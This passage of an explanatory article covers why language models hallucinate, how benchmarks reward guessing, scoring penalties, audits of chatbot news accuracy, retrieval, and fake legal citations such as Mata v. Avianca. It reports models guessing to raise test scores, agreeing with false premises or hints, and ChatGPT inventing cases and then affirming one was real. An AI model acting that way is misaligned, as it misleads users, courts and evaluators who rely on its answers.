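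In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace made-up answers to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. The second is later training, which could teach it to admit ignorance but often doesn't. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, published an earlier version of the theory in September 2025.

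### Writing true statements and recognising them

The theory assumes that the training text contains no errors, to show that a model would still produce false statements. It compares writing true statements with judging whether a statement is true. A model that wrote only true statements could also judge statements correctly, because it would give true ones a high probability and false ones a low probability. So a model that judges badly must also write some false statements.

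To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones, which includes admissions of ignorance, and a set *E* of errors. They then imagine a test. Half of its statements follow the same distribution as the training text, and the other half come at random from *E*. The model accepts a statement as true if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. For any model,

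*err* ≥ 2 × *mis* − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

Here *err* is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, *mis* is the share of the test that it gets wrong, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as true and their total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of two comes from the two mistakes a model can make when it judges statements. It can accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes any statement it accepts with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice that share. The model can also reject a true statement. If δ is small, it gives the statements it rejects about as much total probability as the training distribution does. Each rejected statement gets at most 1/|*E*|, so little of that total can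 go to true statements and most of it goes to false ones.

Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text, and the model gives each of the 365 possible dates, 364 of them false, a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and misjudges the true half of the test. *mis* is therefore 1/2 and δ is zero, which makes the lower limit on errors 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model would write a false date 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

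A model that answered everything with "I don't know" would make no errors. The bound allows for this because δ would be very large, since the model would give all its probability to a phrase that makes up only a small part of any normal text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the statements above the model's threshold had too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions of the text.

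A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense, like a weather forecaster who predicts rain as often as it rains. OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training. The bound therefore explains why a newly pretrained model makes things up, but in principle it need not apply to a finished chatbot.

### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the researchers derived a bound that depends on how often each fact appears in the training text. With at least 99% probability,

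*err* ≥ *s* − 2 / |*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

*N* is the number of training examples, each a question with an answer or an "I don't know". *s* is the share of those examples that answer a question answered nowhere else in the text. |*E*| is now the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, which is 364 for birthdays.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many never appear at all, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has about a one-in-five chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should answer at least about 20% of birthday questions wrongly.

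The 20% is approximate because it leaves out the second and third terms. These lower it by only about one percentage point with a billion training examples, but by about 12 points with a million, so the theorem guarantees much less in that case.

The result also rests on the assumptions that the right answer to each question is random and unrelated to the other answers, that there is only one way to write it, and that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Real questions only roughly meet these conditions, but errors in the training text, or several ways of writing the same fact, should lead to more hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely confirmed the link between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear once.

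Rare facts don't explain every hallucination. Invented references are among the best-known kinds, even though books and articles usually appear many times online, in reference lists and on their authors' websites. The researchers suggest that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores exact titles less reliably than a database.

Letter counting is a clearer case of a model unsuited to its task. In ten separate trials, OpenAI asked the DeepSeek-V3 model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered two or three. The correct answer is one. The word was in the question, but the model reads text as tokens, which can be several letters long. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

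### Why guessing survives later training

Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, said in a talk that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The researchers argue that existing methods for reducing it face a disadvantage because most tests give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that abstains has none, so over thousands of questions the guesser will tend to score higher.

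In a review of ten influential benchmarks, nine gave a model no credit for admitting it didn't know. The tenth, WildBench, may also favour a guess, because its ten-point scale gives an unhelpful reply 3 or 4, while a fair one containing hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows the effect on two OpenAI models. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what each model would score if every error subtracted a point.

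| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5 mini, although o4-mini was wrong more than three times as often. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5 mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5 mini had no less knowledge, but it had scored lower on the ordinary test because it held back guesses.

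It is less certain how much these tests cause hallucination in the chatbots people use. Developers publish their benchmark scores and, according to Kalai and colleagues, also use them to choose training data and methods. But Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of the problem this explains. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models with different scoring rules and compare their errors.

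### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t* / (1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If a model's answer has a probability *c* of being right, its average score is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The average score is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. An answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so the model should abstain. An answer with an 80% chance scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should give it.

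| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Average score at 50% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 | +0.5 |

Some exams for people have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would. They recommend applying this to the benchmarks developers already compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence compared with the rest.

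Researchers tested open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. On the ordinary test, this method cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% of questions to 14%. It also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

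With open rubrics, the method raised all four models' scores at every penalty. Abstaining made no sense at a penalty of zero, so the researchers changed the method there to have the model choose the better of its two answers. The improvement at zero came from that choice rather than from abstaining.

The models were bad at following the stated rule without this help. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

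### Familiar names and weak brakes

Research on models' internals helps explain why they answer when they should abstain. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude declines to answer by default because an internal signal for "can't answer" is normally on. Another signal, which responds to familiar names, switches it off. On this account, a hallucination can occur when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model doesn't have the fact the user wants. For example, a model may have seen a scientist's name on dozens of papers but never their date of birth.

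Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind this research in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from 2024, they built a simplified copy whose internal signals people can interpret. They traced how these signals affected one another, then checked the results by suppressing or adding signals in the real model. The method gave useful insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are ones where it succeeded. They present these cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not that it explains most of what the model does.

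*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already reported similar signals, which indicate whether a model recognises, for example, an athlete or a film. Strengthening particular signals could make a model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent facts about people it didn't. The signals seem to interfere with the parts of the model that carry facts about a name to the place where the answer begins.

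Ferrando and colleagues found these signals using a tool they had trained on the model as it was before chat training, yet the signals also controlled refusals in the finished chatbot. The model had apparently learned to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining, and chat training adapted that ability to control refusals.

Not every model declines to answer by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined small models that seemed to attempt an answer by default, and to give a wrong one when they lacked the fact. Refusals had their own signals, one of which produced the opening token of the refusal, but a search of 32,768 candidate signals found nothing comparable for wrong answers. The difference between models probably comes from later training, so developers may be able to choose which default a model has.

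Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten open models from five developers. Before each model wrote anything, they measured

Δ = *highest score for a token that begins an answer* − *highest score for a token that begins an abstention*

A positive Δ predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of Δ matched what the models did 97.6% of the time. Δ also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, it was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time on average. But Δ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

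The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that affect this choice, typically about 5% of its components. Those in the earlier layers pushed towards answering, while others in later layers pushed towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the earlier push. Multiplying the later components' effect by 1,000 barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models answered.

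Nguyen and colleagues conclude that this is a failure of control, not knowledge, because the model contained information that could have prevented the answer. That fits the theory that models learn to guess for points but doesn't prove it, since the experiment didn't vary how the models were trained. All ten models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Partial knowledge may be harder for a model to handle than none. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no Māori can answer a question in that language with "I don't know", whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is. A larger model has more knowledge, but it may also have partial knowledge of more subjects.

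### Errors about the world and about a document

Researchers often divide hallucinations into two kinds. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the outside world or the training text, like a wrong birthday. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts material the user gave the model, like a summary that puts the next meeting on Tuesday when the uploaded minutes have it on Thursday.

Rare facts in the training text explain many extrinsic errors, but not the wrong meeting day, because the right day was in the context window. The model may have handled the document badly, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the letters of its own name. Search can supply a missing fact, but it can't prevent every hallucination, partly because the model still has to use that fact correctly.

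A document can also lack the answer. Two of the three question sets that Nguyen and colleagues used test for this. In one, a passage looks relevant but doesn't answer the question. In the other, its creators removed a document needed for one step of the reasoning. The study's weakest result came from the first set, where a small Llama model's Δ ranked the answerable question higher only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A passage on the right subject might push a model towards answering, much as a familiar name does, but the study didn't test this explanation.

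Some researchers use "confabulation" for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that change from one attempt to the next. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such changes as a sign that the model has no stable belief about the answer. OpenAI got three different dates, all wrong, when it asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, although the question asked for a date only if the model knew it.

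Having a model answer twice and comparing the answers, as in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, works well for catching confabulation. It works much less well for false beliefs the model learned from its training text, such as popular myths, because the model may repeat the same error every time.

Users can also cause a hallucination by asking a question that assumes something false. Suppose someone asks why Marie Curie refused her second Nobel Prize. She accepted it, but text that follows such a question usually gives a reason, so the most likely continuation is an invented reason. Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which even leading models did not reliably decline to answer questions with false premises, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixed this.

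When Anthropic researchers gave Claude a hard maths problem and an incorrect hint, Claude sometimes produced a plausible argument for the hinted answer instead of working the problem out. Part of the cause may be training on human ratings. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) cites evidence that people sometimes rate agreeable or convincing answers above true ones, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree.

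The chatbot should correct the false premise in the question about Curie rather than reply "I don't know". A scoring system with only three outcomes (right, wrong and abstained) doesn't distinguish such a correction from an ordinary correct answer. Comparing two answers may not help either, since both could accept the false premise.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli set out to prove that no language model can avoid hallucination. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct output, given by a function that a computer could calculate. They say a model hallucinates if its output differs from the function's on any question.

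Xu and colleagues' proof uses a method called diagonalisation. They list all the models in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each question. They define the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's, and so on, so every model in the table is wrong at least once. A variation on the argument makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. They conclude that the same must hold in the real world, because it contains the simpler world used in the proof.

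The proof is valid for its definition of hallucination, but that definition is much broader than the usual one. It includes any output that differs from the correct answer, so a model that says "I don't know" to a question with an answer is hallucinating too. The proof therefore shows that no model can answer every possible question correctly. It also uses correct answers constructed to make the models fail, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot will be wrong about birthdays or case law.

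OpenAI replied in 2025 that hallucinations are inevitable only for models straight from pretraining. As a counterexample, it described a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does some arithmetic with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it would be a poor chatbot because it can answer so little. OpenAI's paper also cites theoretical work which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

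Imamura describes the same trade-off for yes-or-no questions. A standard set of axioms for arithmetic proves some statements and refutes others. Imamura uses long-established results in logic to show that no program that always finishes can answer yes to every statement the axioms prove and no to every statement they refute. A program that always finishes and never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms prove or refute.

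So a model can avoid false answers by abstaining, but it will then leave some answerable questions unanswered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested older OpenAI models on 50 questions. Instructions to abstain when the evidence was insufficient eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test was too small to give a reliable rate, and the mathematics doesn't determine how large the loss must be for everyday questions.

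### What better scoring may not fix

A scoring rule with penalties rewards a model for abstaining when its confidence is low, but it helps much less when the model is confident and wrong. If a model assigns a 95% probability to a myth from its training text, it should answer under every penalty in the table above, including 9 points. The penalty lowers the model's score for that mistake, but the model also needs a way to detect that its confidence is misplaced.

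*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models, distinguishes saying "I don't know" more often from following a stated threshold. A model could learn to abstain on questions that look difficult but still guess on others it knows no more about. The negative scores in Kalai and colleagues' experiment show that telling a model the penalty is not enough. But those models had probably had little training with such rules, so the experiment doesn't show how well they could learn to follow them.

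Kalai and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Users rarely say how confident they want a chatbot to be, so even a model that follows a stated threshold perfectly would have to choose one for ordinary questions. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error could do. A made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone, while getting an acronym wrong usually does little harm. The proposed scoring also gives a model no credit for saying that it is fairly sure, or for leaving out a detail it doubts, although either may help a user more than no answer.

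Users may reward guessing. Imamura cites experiments from 2024 in which many people preferred confident falsehoods, or falsehoods without any warning, to an admission of ignorance. If customers choose chatbots the same way, a developer that trains its model to abstain could lose some of them to a competitor whose model always answers, even if every leaderboard penalised errors.

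## How often chatbots make things up, and what reduces it

A chatbot's hallucination rate depends on what people ask, whether it can search, and how the tester counts "I don't know". Even a single set of results can produce very different rates, so customers can't simply look up which chatbot hallucinates least.

### Three rates from one test

In OpenAI's September 2025 post, o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The reasoning version of GPT-5 mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The later paper gives slightly different figures for both models.

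| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5 mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Questions the model answered | 54% | 76% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 33% | 99% |

To judge how far to trust an answer they already have, a user needs the share of the model's answers that are wrong. GPT-5 mini's advantage is much smaller on that measure, and more than half its answers were false. The share of missed questions that drew a wrong answer measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the fact, and o4-mini nearly always did.

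OpenAI also mentions that some models score almost 100% on SimpleQA. It doesn't explain how in the post, but the most likely reason is search, because the answers are usually on the web. A high score with search is weak evidence of how the same model would do without it.

### A test that subtracts wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a harder test of recall called AA-Omniscience. According to the summary *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, the original version has 6,000 expert-level questions on business, law, health, software, the humanities, and science and engineering.

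A correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and an abstention scores zero, so scores run from −100 to 100. This matches the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the penalty set to 1.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, also reports a "hallucination rate" *h*, the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of partially or not at all. If *a* is the share it got right,

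*wrong answers* = *h*(1 − *a*)

*score* = 100 × [ *a* − *h*(1 − *a*) ]

A high *h* is therefore easy to misread. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives an *h* of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. But the model got more than half the questions right, so it answered only about 40% of all the questions wrongly.

The best models scored barely above zero when the test began in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), but scores have risen considerably since then. The table's shares of wrong answers and Gemini 4 Carbon's share of correct answers were calculated with the formulas above.

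| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 56% | About 40% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 55% | About 22% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | About 24% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | About 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | About 59% | About 5% | 54 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro got no more questions right than Gemini 3 Pro, but it gave only slightly more than half as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the October version, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon and would be ahead of it if errors carried no penalty. With a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on the original version, 44, but scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable because Artificial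 Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

Google and Anthropic roughly swapped positions on hallucination rates within a year. In November 2025, Claude models had the lowest rates and Gemini models had some of the highest. In September 2026, the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 73%, and by October the rate for Google's Carbon was 11%. This suggests that how readily a model guesses depends heavily on choices its developer makes in later training.

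A model with a low hallucination rate can still be of little use. In a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It is a tiny model that abstained on nearly every question it couldn't answer. A model that small can't hold many of the facts in the test, so it would seldom be useful as a source of them.

Developers could also raise their models' scores by training on the test's published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private to check for this, and across 86 models the average scores on the published and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

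### When the answer should come from a document

Other tests give the model a document and ask for a summary or an answer based on it. The grader checks the result only against the document, so a faithful summary of a false article passes.

These tests go out of date too. Vectara, a company that runs a well-known leaderboard of this kind, replaced its original documents with a larger and harder set to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so rates from the old and new leaderboards can't be compared.

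The grader also matters, as it does for jailbreaks. Because existing automatic detectors had limitations, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge, a language model that grades answers using examples in which people have marked the hallucinations.

*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, last updated August 2026) used 204 questions to test whether models would invent evidence for a figure missing from a long text. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. But on AA-Omniscience, which tests recall, GPT-5.5 abstained less often than its peers and gave more wrong answers. A model can apparently be good at detecting when a document lacks a fact but bad at detecting gaps in its own knowledge. A business that wants a chatbot to answer from its manuals would therefore learn little from a recall test.

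### Journalists grade the news

Public broadcasters have tested the chatbot products that people use. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents these broadcasters, worked with the BBC on the largest audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). It covers 22 organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, the organisations put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

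Journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions that weren't in the source. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and some problem in 81%.

Neither figure is a hallucination rate. The most common fault was sourcing, with significant problems in 31% of answers, including links that didn't support the claim and answers with no source. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20% of answers, which is closer to a hallucination rate but also includes outdated information.

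Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. In one answer about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini used a satirical Radio France segment as evidence, altered a quotation from it and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

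How often answers had significant problems depended as much on the question as on the assistant. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had significant problems, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories and on questions that mixed fact with opinion.

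They also rarely declined to answer, refusing only 17 of the 3,113 questions (about 0.5%), which included extra ones chosen by individual broadcasters. The refusal rate in an earlier BBC study was 3%.

In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Broadcasters have a stake in the outcome because chatbots compete with them for readers. Asking for one broadcaster's material may also have made sourcing harder than in ordinary use. Still, the faults in the published examples are specific enough for readers to check.

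### The 2026 audits

A Polish research organisation repeated the exercise and presented its results in January 2026. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that the results were similar to those from other countries. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) reports that the EBU was still citing its 45% figure that July, when it called for AI companies to be accountable for accuracy.

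For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks to see how their answers changed. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But some answers presented old information as current, or applied a rule from one part of the United Kingdom to all of it.

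TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the audit, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several answered correctly on some days (2025, when the women's team won the European title) and gave 2022 on others. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

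Gemini made a subtler mistake when asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, to get 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included arrivals on 1 August. Both source figures were genuine, so a reader who checked only those would have missed the error.

Full Fact and the EBU used different questions and criteria, so the two audits can't show whether chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026. They also leave out some harms that fact-checking can miss. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got facts right but made conspiracy theories seem more legitimate through poor context and judgement.

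### Retrieval

Retrieval, which gives the model documents or search results to answer from, can fail because the software doesn't find the right text, or because the model misuses it. If the software finds a text with the answer with probability *r*, the overall error rate is

*r* × *e*_found + (1 − *r*) × *e*_missing

Here *e*_found and *e*_missing are the model's error rates with and without such a text. Suppose the software finds one for 90% of questions, and the model errs on 3% of those and 50% of the rest. The overall error rate is 2.7% + 5%, or 7.7%. Most of the errors come from the tenth of questions for which the search failed, so training the model to abstain on those could help more than improving its use of the texts it gets. These numbers are invented, but real systems have the same two sources of error.

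ChatEurope, a news site run by European media organisations, offers a chatbot that answers only from its partners' articles and links to them. The chatbot received almost 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. ChatEurope (2026) reports that the approach works when the articles contain the answer, but many users wanted personal advice that news articles can't give. Vague questions were more likely to bring up articles from the wrong period.

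The team also had to make the model rely on the articles rather than its general knowledge. Its first model, the fastest available, left out details from the articles. A slower, more capable model gave clearly better answers. This is the project's own account and includes no error rate, but it shows that good documents don't make up for a weak model.

Searching the open web brings in less reliable material. Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims online, both before and after its fact-checkers had written about those images and claims. Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will retrieve it, or use it instead of the original claim.

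Chatbots can also give invented or broken links. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for Quebec's five main news events every day for a month and told them they could search. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that only 311 of the 839 web addresses they gave led to an actual article. Many of the others were incomplete, which made the answers impossible to check but not necessarily false. The chatbot's summary fully matched the linked article in only 142 cases, or 17% of all the addresses.

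### Legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested leading AI legal research tools that use retrieval and found that they hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. Legal databases ought to suit retrieval well, because they hold the full text of court decisions and lawyers need exact references. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the study as evidence that retrieval doesn't prevent hallucination. The range describes the products tested, so current ones may do better or worse.

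Invented cases can end up even in professional databases. In June 2023 an American judge attached a fake decision to a ruling about a lawyer who had cited it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, imported the fake decision's full text, with links to other fake cases it cited, but removed it within days. Both companies now put warnings on rulings that discuss invented cases and leave the fake citations unlinked.

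Testing has also become stricter. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. The current version checks each piece of work against the documents supplied with the task and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to how a court would treat the work than averaging over many small points, where one invented case would barely lower the score.

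### Training models to abstain

A developer can train a model to abstain by giving it questions with known answers and rewarding it for declining those it would probably get wrong.

The difference between o4-mini and GPT-5 mini suggests that the gains can be large. Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved with almost no loss of correct answers. Neither comparison isolates the effect of this kind of training, since the models differed in other ways.

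Hallucination rates can also rise in a newer model, even when its overall score improves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, but it answered more often when unsure, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar change in Fable 5.1. Compared with Fable 5, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per hundred questions, that is 1.8 more correct answers and about 1.8 more wrong ones. The score stayed level because a penalty of 1 makes each wrong answer cancel out a correct one, but a hospital would probably give wrong answers more weight.

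### Checking answers against sources

A system can also draft an answer, split it into claims and compare each with the passage it cites. It can then correct or delete unsupported claims before the user sees them. The work required depends on what the model has made up. Lexis distinguishes four kinds of invented legal authority, according to UNC Law Library, and each needs a different check.

| What the model invented | What would catch it |
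|---|---|
| The whole citation | Looking it up |
| A case name, attached to a real but unrelated citation | Comparing the name with the case at that citation |
| A quotation from a real case | Searching the text of the case |
| A ruling attributed to a real case | Reading the case and judging what the court decided |

Software can do the first three cheaply and reliably if it has the full text. The last requires interpretation, so a language model doing the check may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. A careless check can also add errors. Both legal databases have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one that shares its citation, which could make the fake look genuine.

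Checking a chatbot's answer against a source cannot correct errors or outdated information in the source itself. Full Fact found chatbots giving the weekly support for asylum seekers as £8.86, although the rate had changed to £9.95 in June 2025. Checking that answer against an old government page would have supported the wrong figure.

Few users check a chatbot's sources themselves. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in a survey of 27 markets for the Reuters Institute, only 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines.

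### Longer reasoning and the case of o3

Longer reasoning lets a model work through a calculation, compare documents or detect a contradiction before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 correctly counted the letters in its own name this way. But reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as someone's birthday. On AA-Omniscience, raising Fable 5.1 from its second-highest reasoning setting to its highest added about one percentage point of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on its "high" setting and 43 on the more expensive "xhigh" setting.

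Reasoning models can hallucinate more than their predecessors. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 reported a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the older reasoning model o1. But o3 also got more questions right, 59% against 47%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and so made more true claims as well as more false ones.

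By September 2025, OpenAI was reporting significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5, especially when it reasoned. The SimpleQA results suggest why later models could improve without giving up reasoning. Both o4-mini, which OpenAI released alongside o3, and the version of GPT-5 mini in that comparison reason before they answer, but o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and GPT-5 mini on 52%. Reasoning gives a model a chance to detect that it lacks a fact, and later training largely determines whether it then abstains or guesses.

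## Harm done by invented answers

A false answer does harm only when someone relies on it, and the person harmed is often someone else. The best-documented cases come from courts, because lawyers look up the decisions their opponents cite and judges publish what they find. That probably makes lawyers look more careless than other users. An invented figure in an office memo may do as much harm without anyone tracing it to a chatbot.

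### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that the claim was too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted court decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the two-year limit. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine".

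Judge Castel describes the conversation in *Mata v. Avianca*, his June 2023 ruling on the lawyers' conduct. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, which it did without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, and then for more, and ChatGPT made it up. His requests assumed that such decisions existed, and models often accept a false premise. Legal citations are also easy to fake. They always follow the same format, as Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks these cases, points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

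Six of the cases cited in the filing did not exist. One, "Varghese", began as a claim over a passenger's death and turned into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Another cited itself as a precedent. But the fakes had plausible case numbers and the names of real judges. Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the filing, had not read any of them.

Avianca's lawyers wrote two weeks later that they couldn't find most of the cases. When Judge Castel ordered Schwartz and LoDuca to submit copies, they sent excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Schwartz had already searched for "Varghese" without finding it. At some point he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was.

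Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name was on a fake decision. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the problem early. Avianca had spent time and money exposing the fakes.

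### A client that lost by default

The toy company Flycatcher sued a group of sellers in New York for trademark infringement. Steven Feldman represented one of them, Affable Avenue. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in Feldman's June 2025 brief did not exist.

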